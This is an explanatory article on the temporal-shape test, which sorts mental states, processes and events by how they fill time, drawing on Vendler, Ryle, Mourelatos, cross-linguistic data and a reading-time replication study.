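# The temporal-shape test: telling mental states from mental events and processes

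## States, processes and events in the mind

The temporal-shape test classifies mental items by how they fill time. A belief can last for years, whether or not the believer thinks about it. Pondering continues in stages until it stops, and noticing happens at a moment. Philosophers of mind use these differences to tell mental states from mental processes and events, and linguists use much the same ones to classify verbs. The test took its modern form in the 1940s and 1950s, mainly through the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle and through Zeno Vendler, a philosopher of language who worked in the United States.

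Suppose Ruth is at her desk from 2:00 to 5:00. She knows her sister's phone number the whole time. From 2:10 to 2:30 she ponders how to seat twelve guests at two tables. Then she works out a seating plan, finishing at 2:45. At 3:07, while reading over the invitation, she notices a typo.

Her knowing lasted the whole three hours, including the time she gave to the guests, and had no opening or closing phase. She pondered for twenty minutes, and if she had broken off at any point, she would still have pondered. Working out the plan also took time, but it had an end point, so if she had given up after ten minutes, she would not have worked out the plan. The noticing took up no time. Reading led up to it but was not an early part of it.

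An item's temporal shape is how it fills time, whether by obtaining, unfolding or happening at a moment. In *The Mind's Construction*, Soteriou (2013) bases an account of consciousness on distinctions of this kind, between aspects of the mind that obtain over time, those that unfold over time, and those that continue to occur throughout an interval.

The main distinction is between states, which obtain, and events and processes, which happen or go on. A state is a way that someone is. Steward (2018), in *Occurrent States*, takes up a remark by the philosopher William Robinson that talk of states is often little more than a variant of ordinary description. To be in a state of being cold, for example, is to be cold. "Knows" is a verb, but it works more like "cold" than like "runs", and Vendler wrote that in such cases "the role of verb melts into that of predicate". States, as Steward puts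 it, obtain but do not unfold. They can still vary over time. Someone who believes for sixty years that Beijing is the capital of China may be surer of it in her forties than in her eighties, but neither decade is a phase of the believing in the way that the first mile is a phase of a walk.

Two further words mark the same divide. "Occurrent" describes what happens or goes on. "Standing" describes what a person has even when nothing relevant is going on in her mind, as Ruth has the phone number while she thinks about chairs. (The phrase "occurrent belief" sits awkwardly across the two, and writers mean different things by it.)

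### Tense and aspect

Tense places a situation in the past, present or future. Aspect concerns how a sentence presents the situation's course over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014) follows the linguist Bernard Comrie, who distinguished the perfective, which presents a situation as a single whole, from the imperfective, which presents its internal structure. "Ruth worked out a plan" and "Ruth was working out a plan" are both in the past tense but differ in aspect, and only the first entails that she finished.

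English marks the contrast with the progressive ("is doing" or "was doing"), while Russian has separate verb forms. A Russian speaker uses the imperfective *pisal* to say that Peter was writing a letter when a phone call interrupted him, and the perfective *napisal* to say that he wrote the letter and took it to the post office.

Linguists call this contrast of forms grammatical aspect. They use "lexical aspect" for the temporal character a verb has whatever its form. The temporal-shape test uses the first to identify the second. A person checks which forms a verb can take and infers whether it reports a state, a process or an event. Tense matters much less, since "knew", "knows" and "will know" all report the same kind of condition at different times.

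### Vendler's four classes

Vendler set out his scheme in "Verbs and Times" (1957), republished in *Linguistics in Philosophy* (1967). Crowther's *Verbs, Times and Objects*, written sixty years after the original paper, lays out the steps of the scheme. Vendler first separates what can be under way from what cannot. Someone can be in the middle of pondering or working out a plan, but not in the middle of knowing a phone number or, Vendler thought, noticing a typo.

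Some things that can be under way have a built-in end point. If Ruth stops pondering, she has still pondered, but if she stops working out the plan, she may not have worked it out. Vendler called things with a built-in end point accomplishments and the open-ended kind activities. He divided things that cannot be under way into states, which may last, and achievements, which take no time.

| Vendler's class | How it fills time | Mental example | Bodily example | Three-way division |
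|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Obtains for a period, without phases | Knowing a phone number | Being cold | State |
| Activity | Goes on, with no set end | Pondering a problem | Running | Process |
| Accomplishment | Takes time and has a built-in end | Working out a proof | Running a mile | Event (extended) |
| Achievement | Happens at a moment | Noticing a typo | Reaching a summit | Event (momentary) |

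The names are technical terms, so an achievement need not be a success. Filip's (2021) survey of the linguistic literature, *Lexical Aspect (Aktionsart)*, lists losing something and dying among the standard examples.

Vendler also gave each class a formula, its "time schema". On Filip's summary, activities and accomplishments belong to periods of time, whereas states and achievements hold at instants. Only accomplishments and achievements require that the time be unique and definite. Ruth was pondering at twenty past two because that moment lies in some period throughout which she pondered. She was working out the plan at twenty to three because that moment lies in the one period in which she worked it out. She noticed the typo at exactly one instant. At any instant between two and five, she knew the phone number.

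Many later writers use three categories instead of four: state, process and event. Processes are Vendler's activities. Events include both his accomplishments and his achievements, because each is a completed happening, long or short. One reason for the change was that Vendler had concentrated on what people do, and "activity" is an odd name for something like water running. The new division also takes the whole sentence into account because, as Alexander Mourelatos objected to Vendler in 1978, "was running a mile" reports a process even though "ran a mile" reports an event.

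In 1986 the linguist Emmon Bach proposed that events stand to processes as things stand to stuff. Soup comes in any quantity, while a bowl of soup is one item. Similarly, pondering can go on for any length of time, while working out a plan is one item with a definite end. So one can count events. Ruth noticed one typo and might have noticed three, but it is hard to say how many ponderings she did. Bach also split momentary events into culminations, such as reaching the top at the end of a climb, and happenings. He classed noticing and recognising as happenings, which makes sense because people notice typos they were not looking for.

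The test starts from verbs, but its conclusions are supposed to be about minds. Verkuyl's *Aspectual Classes and Aspectual Composition* describes the scheme as a classification of situations, as people perceive and think of them, for which Vendler supplied linguistic criteria. Vendler moved freely between classifying verbs and classifying what they describe. Crowther observes that Vendler labels "watches" an activity verb and seems to infer from this that watching is an activity. Crowther does the same, stating his assumption that the enquiry concerns concepts and not just accidental features of English.

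He also limits it to what he calls manifest temporal properties, those a person can recognise by reflection, without inference. That it took a few moments to read a sentence is a manifest property of the reading, but the frequency of the electrical pulses in the reader's brain is not. This limit helps explain why Ruth's knowing her sister's number need not have phases, even though her neurons are busy all afternoon and some of that activity presumably keeps the number available to her. The test classifies the knowing, not the brain activity, which has its own temporal shape.

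### Where the distinction came from

Philosophers usually trace the distinction to a passage in Aristotle's *Metaphysics*. Aristotle observes that someone who is seeing has already seen, and someone who is thinking has already thought, but someone who is building a house has not yet built it, and someone who is learning something has not yet learnt it. He called building and learning movements, which are incomplete while they last, and seeing and thinking actualities, which already contain their end.

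Aristotle's distinction resembles Vendler's, but only loosely. Aristotle counts walking as a movement, alongside building, whereas Vendler counts it as an activity, complete enough at any point. In *Kinēsis vs. energeia*, Burnyeat (2022) accepts that Aristotle wrote the passage and reads it as being about aspect, not tense. But he argues that it is an isolated fragment, that it does not belong where editors print it, and that the distinction appears nowhere else in Aristotle's works. Linguists still speak of "Aristotelian" classes, but if Burnyeat is right, only this one passage supports the label.

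The modern source is Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle was attacking the picture of the mind as a private theatre of hidden events, and he thought philosophers had posited these events by misreading verbs. We can call a cow a ruminant even when it is not ruminating. Similarly, saying that someone knows or aspires to something describes what she is able or prone to do, and no episode need be taking place. Ryle then divided the verbs that do report episodes into those that name tasks, such as looking and searching, and those that name success in a task, such as seeing and finding. On his view, a philosopher who mistakes seeing for a further performance on top of looking will search for something that does not exist.

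According to Crowther, Vendler inherited most of his typology from Ryle and tidied it. Vendler also corrected Ryle's view that seeing is always an instantaneous success, never a state or process. He imagined a witness who is asked how long he saw the killer and replies that he saw him all the time he was in the courtroom. That seeing lasted, so "see" must sometimes report a state, even if at other times it means "spot". One word can have more than one temporal shape, so anyone applying the test has to establish how the word is being used before classifying what it reports.

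In *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963), Anthony Kenny proposed his own division into states, activities and performances. In the 1970s the linguist David Dowty brought Vendler's classes into formal semantics.

Ryle's claim about knowledge goes further than Vendler's. Calling knowing a state, as Vendler did, describes how it extends over time, whereas Ryle's claim that it is a disposition concerns what it consists in. Ryle was also suspicious of "states of believing" if these were supposed to be conditions inside a person that nobody else could find. A philosopher can accept that knowing has the temporal shape of a state and reject Ryle's further claims. Longworth (2025), in *Gilbert Ryle as a Fidgetty Cook Wilsonian*, still treats it as an open question whether factual knowledge is a capacity or something categorical, perhaps a qualitative state, an event or an activity.

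### Why the sorting matters

Philosophers commonly call belief, pain, judgement and decision "mental states". McGinn, in *Ontology of Mind*, complains that he and his colleagues routinely talk of mental states, events and processes but explain very little of what they mean. The four examples differ in temporal shape. A belief obtains, while judging and deciding happen at times that one could in principle give. Pain is harder to classify, because being in pain looks like a state, but a throb or stab of pain is surely something that happens. An argument that generalises from one of these examples to all "mental states" may therefore be wrong about the others.

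Ryle held that a motive cannot be a cause because it is not something that happens. A man's politeness may explain why he passes the salt, but it does not explain why he passes it at that moment, just as a glass's brittleness does not explain why it breaks at ten o'clock. He passes the salt then because he hears his neighbour ask for it, and the glass breaks then because a stone hits it. Ryle's conclusion depends on the disputable premise that only happenings are causes. Even without that premise, standing conditions differ from triggers, and a theory that treats beliefs and decisions as the same kind of thing misses this difference. Steward's *The Ontology of Mind* (2000) makes the related criticism that much of contemporary philosophy of mind wrongly treats states as particular items resembling events.

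The distinction matters more for consciousness. Brian O'Shaughnessy, whom Steward discusses at length, held that no experience is a state. In his view, someone who stares at a motionless scene for several minutes still undergoes something that renews itself from moment to moment, whereas her knowledge that 9 and 5 make 14 simply continues. If he is right, an account of having a belief cannot be applied unchanged to having an experience. Headaches are a difficult case for him because having a headache seems to be both an experience and a state.

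How we assign responsibility also depends on whether we are judging a process, an event or a state. Ryle pointed out that a man can scan a hedgerow carefully or haphazardly, but cannot see the nest carefully or haphazardly. Similarly, if Ruth had missed the typo, a critic could fault her for careless reading but not for careless noticing, because there is no such thing. A decision happens at a particular time, so the critic can ask whether she decided not to invite an uncle before or after she heard that he was ill. If what matters is whether she believed that he was ill, when she formed the belief may not matter. The critic needs to know whether she still believed it when she sent the invitations, and she may have believed it then without thinking about him.

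## Testing a sentence by tense and the progressive

English grammar offers a quick first test of temporal shape. At twenty past two, a visitor could say that Ruth was pondering the seating, but "Ruth was knowing her sister's number" would sound odd. Vendler began from this contrast, reasoning that only something with successive phases can be under way. Later linguists found many exceptions, so checking only whether a verb can take "-ing" often gives the wrong answer, though a longer procedure catches most of the errors.

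### The test in five steps

1. Fix the whole sentence, including any object or "that" clause, and the occasion of its use. The verb "think" has no single temporal shape, but "Ruth thinks that her uncle is ill" does.
2. Put the sentence in the progressive and keep its meaning the same. "Ruth is pondering the seating" passes, and "Ruth is knowing her sister's number" fails. If the new sentence is acceptable but means something different, the result applies only to the new sentence.
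3. Ask whether the progressive sentence answers "What is she doing?" As Steward points out, a state is never the right answer to this question or to "What's going on?" The second wording suits things that people undergo, such as a headache that is getting worse.
4. Put the sentence in the simple present, and see whether it reports how things are now or what regularly happens. "Ruth knows the number" is about now. "Ruth runs" means that she runs regularly, and it can be true while she sits at her desk.
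5. If the progressive fails, find out why. One way is to ask "What happened?" The reply "She noticed a typo" makes sense, but "She knew her sister's number" does not.

The last step matters because states and achievements both fail the second step. States fail it because they have no phases, and achievements because they are over in a moment. Anyone who stopped at the second step would put knowing and noticing in the same class.

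Here are the results for four items from Ruth's afternoon and for her belief about her uncle.

| Sentence | Progressive | Answers "What is she doing?" | Simple present | Why the progressive fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth knew her sister's number | Odd | No | "Knows" reports now | No phases | State |
| Ruth believed that her uncle was ill | Odd | No | "Believes" reports now | No phases | State |
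| Ruth pondered the seating | Fine | Yes | "Ponders" reports a habit | It does not fail | Process or extended event |
| Ruth worked out a seating plan | Fine | Yes | "Works out" reports a habit | It does not fail | Process or extended event |
| Ruth noticed a typo | Odd | No | "Notices" reports a habit | Over in a moment | Momentary event |

The steps do not separate pondering from working out a plan, since both can be under way. To tell them apart, we also need to ask whether Ruth would still have pondered, or worked out a plan, if she had stopped early.

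Moot (2011), in the lecture slides *"Verbs and Times" Vendler (1957)*, lists stage directions, sports reports and newspaper headlines as exceptions to the rule that the simple present reports a habit. For example, "Ruth notices a typo and reaches for her pen" is good English in a script but doesn't report a habit. "I promise to come" doesn't report a habit either, because the speaker makes the promise by saying it. The fourth step therefore works best if one imagines the sentence in an ordinary conversation about how things are now.

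A habit is itself a state. "Ruth ponders the seating before every party" may be true of her for thirty years, and that condition has no phases, even though each bout of pondering does. Linguists call this coercion, a shift in what a phrase reports caused by the words or forms around it, in this case the tense. So when the fourth step yields a habit, it shows that the original item was not a state, even though the test sentence itself reports one.

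Textbooks give further tests, but some are unreliable for mental verbs. Stative verbs tend to sound odd with "deliberately" or "carefully", as commands, and after "What she did was ...". But Moot warns that these tests presuppose an agent. "What the storm did was destroy the village" sounds bad to him, although destroying a village is clearly not a state. The warning applies to much of mental life. Nobody notices a typo deliberately, so anyone who relied on that adverb would misclassify noticing as a state. Moot considers the progressive and "What happened?" the most reliable tests.

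The tests can still disagree. According to Filip, they do not pick out Vendler's four classes neatly, because each responds to a property that more than one class may have, such as duration, change or an end point. A mixed result is therefore a reason to check which property caused it, and counting passes and failures would not help.

### Mourelatos's correction

Vendler's own examples show why the first step requires a whole sentence. He spoke of classifying verbs, but Filip observes that all his examples of accomplishments are longer phrases, such as "run a mile" and "draw a circle". The object matters because it gives the activity a set end, which running alone lacks.

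Mourelatos argued in 1978 that this still puts the difference in the wrong place. Vendler had contrasted running with running a mile by what is true of their parts. If someone has been running for half an hour, he has been running for every period within that half hour, but Vendler thought the same did not hold of running a mile. Mourelatos's reply, as Steward sets it out, is that it does hold as long as the sentence stays in the progressive. Someone who was running a mile from noon to ten past was also running a mile from noon to five past, although he did not run a mile in those first five minutes.

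The two inferences can be put side by side, with any suitable verb phrase in place of "work out a plan":

- If Ruth was working out a plan from 2:30 to 2:45, then she was working out a plan during every shorter period between those times.
- If Ruth worked out a plan from 2:30 to 2:45, it does not follow that she worked out a plan during any shorter period between those times.

"Was working out a plan" and "worked out a plan" have the same verb and object and differ only in aspect. Mourelatos concluded that the first reports a process, as "was pondering" does, and that the second reports a completed event. The table therefore cannot give "work out" a single final result, because whether working out a plan is a process or an event depends on the sentence.

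The verb's subject and objects matter as well. "Ruth worked out a plan" reports one completed thing, but "Ruth worked out plans all afternoon" reports something that could have gone on indefinitely. Under Henk Verkuyl's rule, as presented in Moot's slides, a sentence with a verb of change describes an event if the subject and objects all specify a quantity, as "a plan" does, and an activity if any of them leaves the quantity open, as "plans" does. On the same analysis, the objects of a stative verb make no difference. Ruth is in a state whether she knows one phone number or knows phone numbers in general.

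The verb does not settle the result alone, as Mourelatos showed, but it limits how the rest of the sentence can affect it. We can easily switch between "was working out" and "worked out" without changing the verb's meaning, but no such switch gives "know" a process reading, at least not without a special context.

Processes in Mourelatos's sense need no agent, which makes the category useful for describing the mind, since much of what happens there isn't something anyone does. For example, "Her anger was rising" reports a process, but it would be a strange answer to "What was she doing?"

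### Results that mislead

"Think" is the most common source of mistakes about mental items because it can describe a state or a process. In "Ruth thinks that her uncle is ill", the simple present describes an opinion she holds now, which is a state. "Ruth is thinking about her uncle" describes something she is doing, which is a process. She can do that without having any opinion about his health, and she can hold the opinion while thinking only about chairs. Keeping the words after the verb helps avoid the mistake, since "that" usually goes with the state and "about" with the process.

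The past tense of "think" can also report something that happened at a moment, as in "'He must be ill,' she thought when she saw the empty chair." *Content and the Stream of Consciousness* discusses the philosopher Peter Geach's view of such thoughts. Geach agreed that a mental image could be before someone's mind for as long as a beetle takes to cross a table, but he thought it nonsense to say that someone "was thinking" a given thought for that long. For Geach, Lewis Carroll's White Knight "was thinking of a plan" only in that he had a series of thoughts, and the progressive applies to the series.

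Geach's grammatical claim is too strong. "I was thinking that we could put the twins by the door" is ordinary English, with a "that" clause and a progressive verb. But the sentence does not obviously count against his view of thoughts, because it need not describe a single thought that lasts over time. The speaker may mean that she was considering a proposal, which is a process containing several thoughts, or she may be politely making a suggestion.

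Sentences like "I'm loving it" seem to show that loving can be under way, but Filip attributes them to a shift in which a verb that normally reports a lasting condition reports a temporary one. The progressive suggests that the lasting condition may not hold. For example, someone who does not live in London permanently can naturally say "I'm living in London." Similarly, a person who is loving a concert is enjoying it now and may never think of it again. A classifier should therefore replace "is loving" with "is enjoying" before running the test. The result is not evidence about whether love is a state.

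In "He is being silly", "being" means roughly "behaving", and the sentence needs a subject who can control the behaviour. Filip's examples show that we can say that John is being noisy, but not that a river is. We can say that Bill is being difficult, but not that he is being tall, asleep or ill. So "He is silly" reports a trait, which is a state, while "He is being silly" reports conduct. Moot adds that someone who is being an idiot can improve more easily than someone who is an idiot.

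Adverbs of degree can also make the progressive acceptable. "John is believing that the earth is flat" sounds wrong, but "John is believing more and more in his abilities" is fine. The second sentence describes a change in how strongly John believes. The change has stages, but it does not follow that the believing does. If removing "more and more" makes the sentence odd again, the progressive applied to the change.

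Verbs of posture show that an acceptable progressive need not report change or conduct. "The book is lying on the table" is good English, although the book is doing nothing. Filip concludes that the progressive does not require successive phases. It may be enough that the condition is temporary or could easily have been otherwise. "New Orleans is lying at the mouth of the Mississippi" is odd because cities, unlike books, do not move.

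The verb "hope" seems to be such a case. "Ruth is hoping that her uncle will come" is ordinary English, so it passes the second step. But "Ruth hopes that her uncle will come" describes much the same condition at the same time, not a habit. With "ponder", the simple present usually describes a habit, while the progressive describes something happening now. If the simple present can replace the progressive without changing the time or the topic, the progressive is weak evidence of a process.

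### Reaching a summit and noticing a typo

Vendler held that achievements do not take the progressive, yet "She was reaching the summit" is an ordinary sentence. Crowther's *Verbs, Times and Objects* treats such sentences as describing a longer process whose end point is the achievement. A climber who was reaching the summit was making the final push towards it, and the arrival itself still took no time. One can check this with a climber who turns back. If a storm forced her down ten metres from the top, she was reaching the summit even though she never reached it.

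The progressive does not cover the whole climb, though. Vendler noted that if it takes three hours to reach the top, the climber cannot say "I am reaching the top" throughout those three hours. Filip gives a parallel case from the linguist Susan Rothstein. A woman who has just set out on an hour's walk to the station is walking to the station, but she is not yet arriving there. It is also odd to say that someone is halfway through arriving. Filip holds that the meaning of verbs such as "arrive" includes a short run-up to the event, so their progressives need no special explanation.

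"Notice" behaves differently. "The critic is noticing the new picture, but she hasn't noticed it yet" is close to a contradiction, whereas "The train is arriving, but it hasn't arrived yet" is not. So there is no process of noticing that could be cut short before the noticing occurs. When people do say "is noticing", Filip finds, they may be describing the moment as though in slow motion, or they may mean a series, as in "The editor is noticing mistakes and typos in the manuscript". If Ruth had spent ten minutes noticing typos, the series would have lasted ten minutes, but each noticing would still have been momentary.

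This contrast helps with other mental events. "She was reaching a decision" is like the summit case, because deliberation leads up to the decision and she might have been called away first. "She was recognising him" is more like noticing. "She was gradually realising that he was right" is harder to classify, since realisation can come in stages. If she could have been doing it without ever having done it, the progressive reports what leads up to the event. Otherwise, it may report a series of events, or a momentary event described slowly.

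### Verbs with several senses

Like "see", some other mental verbs have more than one established sense. The repair is to test one sentence for each.

| Verb | State | Process | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | From her desk she sees the lake | She is seeing *Carmen* on television | She suddenly saw the typo |
| Remember | She remembers her old address | She was remembering her schooldays | At last she remembered his name |
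| Understand | She understands French | She is understanding more each day | Then she understood why he had left |

The *Carmen* example comes from Vendler, who allowed that "I am seeing *Carmen* on TV" might answer "What are you doing?", although he denied that "I am seeing" normally could. Seeing the opera takes the three hours that the opera lasts. Vendler also thought that someone who claims to have seen *Carmen* means that he saw all four acts. Crowther doubts that this holds for everything one can see over time, since he could say that he saw the Trooping of the Colour, a military parade in London, without having seen every part of it. He accepts it for artistic performances, where people normally expect to see the whole thing. The object of "see" therefore selects the sense of the verb and, in cases like *Carmen*, helps to fix how long the seeing takes.

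"Remember" has several senses that are easy to confuse, which matters in disputes about memory. A woman who remembers her old address is in a state, because the address is available to her. When she finally remembers a man's name, that is an event, and when she spends the evening remembering her schooldays, that is a process. The question "How long does remembering take?" makes good sense when asked about the evening but little sense when asked about the address.

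The process sentence for "understand" describes a change of degree. It belongs in the table only in the same way as "John is believing more and more". Learning and coming to understand may have phases, but the understanding someone has on a given day need not have them.

Vendler noticed that even "know" has a momentary use, as in "And then suddenly I knew!" One could say that "know" has two meanings, or that "suddenly" coerces its single stative meaning into the report of an onset. Filip treats the line between these options as unclear. The classification of the sentence doesn't depend on the choice, because either way it reports an event, the start of a state of knowing.

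### How far the test depends on English

Most native speakers would reject "I am knowing the answer". Hindsill (2007), in *Its a Process and an Event*, collected real examples of this supposedly impossible form. A comic-book writer who hoped to direct a film of his work said of meeting the producers, "I'm knowing they're probably going to bump me". A basketball player said of a good run of shots, "I was knowing they were going in, not hoping they were going in." The writer's knowledge concerned a situation that would soon be over, and the player was describing an unusual frame of mind.

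Hindsill concludes from these sentences that a linguist learns more by asking what "am knowing" would mean than by marking it ungrammatical, because the answer can often predict the contexts in which people use it. The second step of the test needs the same approach. Few progressives are simply impossible, so the tester has to ask what changes when somebody uses one.

The form is nevertheless rare in standard English. The Corpus of Historical American English, which holds some 400 million words from the 1810s to the 2000s, contains 132 instances of "love" in the progressive and 66 of "know", or about one progressive "know" for every six million words. A search of two British newspapers found no progressive "know". These counts support Vendler's starting point as a description of what people usually write, but they do not show why people write that way, since a form can be rare because people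 seldom have occasion to use it.

Other varieties of English use the progressive with stative verbs more freely. Hindsill's impression, not based on a survey, is that "am knowing" is common in some varieties of African American, Southern American and Indian English. eWAVE's *Datapoint Indian English/Wider range of uses of progressive be + V-ing*, an entry in an electronic atlas of English varieties, rates this use as "pervasive or obligatory" in Indian English and gives the example "We are knowing each other."

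*Progressive aspect and stative verbs in Outer Circle varieties* (2015) compares corpora of spoken and written Indian, Kenyan and Black South African English. ("Outer Circle" is linguists' term for the varieties of countries such as India and Kenya, where English is an established second language.) All three use the progressive with stative verbs proportionally more often than British English does. Indian English uses the progressive least of the three, and Black South African English uses it most. This ranking does not conflict with the atlas's rating, which describes how widespread a pattern is among speakers, not how often they use it.

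In these varieties, the progressive mainly conveys that something extends over time. That is true of states as well as processes, so an acceptable "We are knowing each other" is not evidence that knowing unfolds. The sentence means that the acquaintance has lasted, not that it is partway to completion. The second step therefore depends on what the progressive means in the local variety. A classifier who ignored this would conclude that friends in Delhi know each other in a different way from friends in Leeds.

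German poses a different problem because speakers don't have to use a progressive for things under way. "Ruth denkt nach" can mean that she is pondering or that she ponders, and "Ruth weiß die Nummer" ("Ruth knows the number") is also in the simple present. The second and fourth steps therefore help little. The third still helps, since "Sie denkt nach" is a good answer to "Was macht sie gerade?" ("What is she doing just now?") and "Sie weiß die Nummer" is not. German also has a phrase for being in the middle of something, "dabei sein", which fits working out a plan but not knowing a number.

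French divides these verbs differently, using two simple past tenses, the *imparfait* and the more literary *passé simple*. Moot reports a proposal by Hans Kamp and Christian Rohrer that the *imparfait* goes with states and the *passé simple* with everything else. He then refines it, because a process can also take the *imparfait*. "Elle savait" (she knew) and "elle réfléchissait" (she was pondering) are both in the *imparfait*, although English uses different forms for them. The *passé simple* "elle sut" tends to mean that she found out. On this refined view, the French tenses contrast what has no set end with what is complete, so they group knowing with pondering and separate both from noticing. French speakers can still tell knowing from pondering by another test, such as asking what the person is doing.

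The Japanese verb form *-te iru* (or *-de iru*) can describe an action under way, as English "-ing" does, but with verbs of change it usually describes the condition that the change has left behind. *Hashitte iru* means "is running", while *shinde iru*, from the verb for dying, describes someone who is dead, not someone who is dying. The ordinary way to say that someone knows something is *shitte iru*. The plain verb *shiru* means to find out or come to know, so *shitte iru* describes the condition of someone who has done so, not a process under way.

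English has a basic verb for the state of knowing and needs a phrase, "come to know", for the event, while Japanese has a basic verb for the event and derives the form for the state from it. Speakers of both languages can still report a condition without phases, which counts against the suspicion that knowing is a state only because of an English rule about "-ing". The difference also shows that we cannot assume a verb's test result in one language holds for its counterpart in another.

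Verb forms can carry information unrelated to temporal shape. For example, a Japanese speaker can use the plain form *omou* to give her own present opinion, but she would normally use *omotte iru* to report someone else's. The choice of form here depends on whose opinion it is, not on whether the opinion is a state or a process.

It is an open question how much of this classification all languages share. Filip cites Bach's suggestion that the division into states, processes and events is "probably universal". She also discusses a more cautious suggestion from Kai von Fintel and Lisa Matthewson that languages may share only building blocks, such as change, duration and end points, and may combine them into different classes. The Japanese and French examples fit this second suggestion well, but they are also compatible with Bach's, since a language can mark a distinction by means other than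 verb forms.

### Reading times

Gennari and Poeppel (2003), in *Processing correlates of lexical semantic complexity*, tested whether eventive verbs, which report events, take longer to process than stative verbs, which report states. They reasoned that they should, because an event has a causal structure and a state does not. Eventive verbs took longer in both of their experiments, one in which people decided whether strings of letters were words and one in which people read sentences at their own pace.

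Levinson, Raju and colleagues (2025), in *Multitasking Events in English*, tried to reproduce the reading result with 44 pairs of sentences from the original study. In one pair, a young detective either "disliked his senior partner" or "inspected the crime scene". They used three tasks. In self-paced reading, people press a key to reveal each part of the sentence. In the stop-making-sense task, they signal as soon as a sentence no longer makes sense. In the maze task, they build the sentence by choosing the right continuation over a wrong one at each point. The table gives the estimated extra time for eventive verbs, on a logarithmic scale.

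| Task | Participants | Estimated difference | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced reading | 75 | 0.006 | 0.013 | Above 0.1 |
| Stop making sense | 131 | 0.003 | 0.02 | Above 0.1 |
| Maze | 48 | 0.040 | 0.026 | Above 0.1 |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the differences are about 0.6, 0.3 and 4 per cent. All three are in the predicted direction, but none is statistically distinguishable from zero. The standard errors do not rule out a small effect, especially in the maze task, and Levinson and colleagues did not repeat the single-word experiment. Still, their studies had greater statistical power than the originals, so the 2003 finding is not reliable evidence that readers treat the two kinds of verb differently.

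Even if the difference had replicated, it would have been only limited evidence about the mind. Reading times measure the effort of understanding a sentence, and a sentence about dislike could be quick or slow to read whatever the temporal shape of dislike. The failure to replicate therefore does not affect the classification, but it removes one piece of support for the idea that the classes correspond to a general difference in how people process verbs.

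The maze task did reproduce an effect of coercion that Jonathan Brennan and Liina Pylkkänen had reported in 2010. "According to the review the critic hated the popular actress" uses "hated" in its ordinary stative sense. In "Within moments the critic hated the popular actress", readers take "hated" to mean "began to hate". They took longer over the second kind of sentence, by an estimated 0.097 on the same scale, or roughly 10 per cent (p < 0.001). Some of the difference might have arisen because "hated" is less expected after "within moments", so Levinson and colleagues used the language model GPT-2 to estimate how predictable each word was. The type of sentence still helped to explain the times after they accounted for predictability. Readers seem to do extra work when a time phrase makes a state verb report the start of the state, as "suddenly" does in "And then suddenly I knew!"

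## Testing by duration and instants

The progressive can't tell pondering from working out a plan, but we can distinguish them by taking something true of a whole period and asking what follows about the period's parts, as Mourelatos did when he corrected Vendler.

Philosophers and linguists call something homogeneous if what is true of a whole period is also true of its parts. Vendler's four classes differ in this respect. In the table, I is a period from t1 to t2, J is any shorter period within it, and t is an instant. The arrow means "it follows that".

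| Class | Formal pattern | In words |
|---|---|---|
| State | S(I) → S(t), for every t in I | If a state holds from t1 to t2, it holds at every instant between them |
| Process | P(I) → P(J), for every J in I (perhaps only if J lasts at least m) | If a process goes on from t1 to t2, it goes on in every shorter period between them, perhaps down to some minimum length m |
| Accomplishment | A(I) → not A(J), for every J in I | If an accomplishment took from t1 to t2, nobody completed it within a shorter part of that time |
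| Achievement | N(t) → not N(K), for every period K longer than an instant | An achievement has a time but no length |

Aspect affects these inferences. The teaching notes *Aspect*, by Esipova, Theiler and Champollion, help explain why by comparing the time a sentence is about (T) with the time the situation takes up (E). State sentences and progressives place T inside E. For example, "She was working out a plan at twenty to three" places that moment inside a longer stretch of work. The simple past of an event verb places E inside T, so "She worked out a plan that afternoon" places all the work inside the afternoon.

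When T is inside E, we can always shorten T, so the inferences for states and processes go from a period to its parts. We can always lengthen T when E is inside it. For example, if Ruth worked out a plan between two and five, she worked one out between noon and midnight. But if she was pondering from two to five, it does not follow that she was pondering from noon to midnight.

### "For an hour" and "in an hour"

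A quicker test uses phrases of duration. "For" goes with states and processes, and "in" goes with accomplishments. Ruth knew the number for years and pondered for twenty minutes, but she worked out the plan in fifteen minutes. "She pondered in twenty minutes" is odd, and so is "She worked out the plan for fifteen minutes", unless it means that she worked on it and stopped. Noticing does not go with "for" at all, so "She noticed the typo for ten minutes" is odd too.

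Filip reports an explanation that compares time with quantities of stuff. We can speak of five pounds of apples but not five pounds of a boy, because a boy is already one item. Likewise, "for an hour" measures something that does not come in units of its own. The linguist Manfred Krifka made this precise by requiring that "for" apply to what is cumulative. Two successive stretches of pondering add up to a longer stretch of pondering, whereas two completed proofs add up to two proofs. Knowing is cumulative too, so "for an hour" cannot separate states from processes, and we still need the progressive to do that.

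"In" can mislead because it sometimes measures the time before something starts. "Sally knew the answer in five seconds" means that five seconds passed before she knew it. We can tell these uses apart by asking what was going on during the time measured. Ruth was working out her plan throughout the fifteen minutes, but Sally did not know the answer during the five seconds. Similarly, in "Sam reached the summit in five hours", the five hours are the time he spent climbing before he reached it.

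"For" can also change what a sentence reports. "Visitors arrived for an hour" describes a series of arrivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Pollini played Opus 111 for two weeks". A listener who knows that Opus 111 is a Beethoven sonata lasting about 25 minutes will understand that Pollini played it repeatedly. Someone who doesn't know this might think the piece is very long.

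Phrases such as "at 3:07" suit achievements best. "Ruth noticed a typo at 3:07" is natural, whereas "Ruth pondered at 3:07" suggests that she began then. "Ruth knew her sister's number at 3:07" sounds odd, although it is true. Filip's explanation is that picking out one instant is uninformative when the same thing is true of all the instants around it. The oddness disappears when the instant matters. If a safe opened at 3:07, a detective might well ask who knew the combination at 3:07.

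### A worked example

Tom, a logic student, starts on a problem at 2:00. From then until 3:00 he knows the rules of the system and ponders the problem. He works out a proof in the hour, writing the last line at 3:00. At 2:17 he notices an error in his draft. The table shows what each of these descriptions implies about an instant, a shorter period and a longer period.

| Given | At 2:17 | From 2:20 to 2:30 | From 1:00 to 4:00 |
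|---|---|---|---|
| He knew the rules from 2:00 to 3:00 | He knew them | He knew them | It does not follow that he knew them throughout |
| He pondered from 2:00 to 3:00 | He was pondering | He was pondering | It does not follow that he pondered throughout |
| Working out the proof took from 2:00 to 3:00 | He was working it out and had not finished | He was working it out and did not finish | He worked out a proof at some point within this time |
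| He noticed the error at 2:17 | He noticed it | That noticing was already over | He noticed an error at some point within this time |

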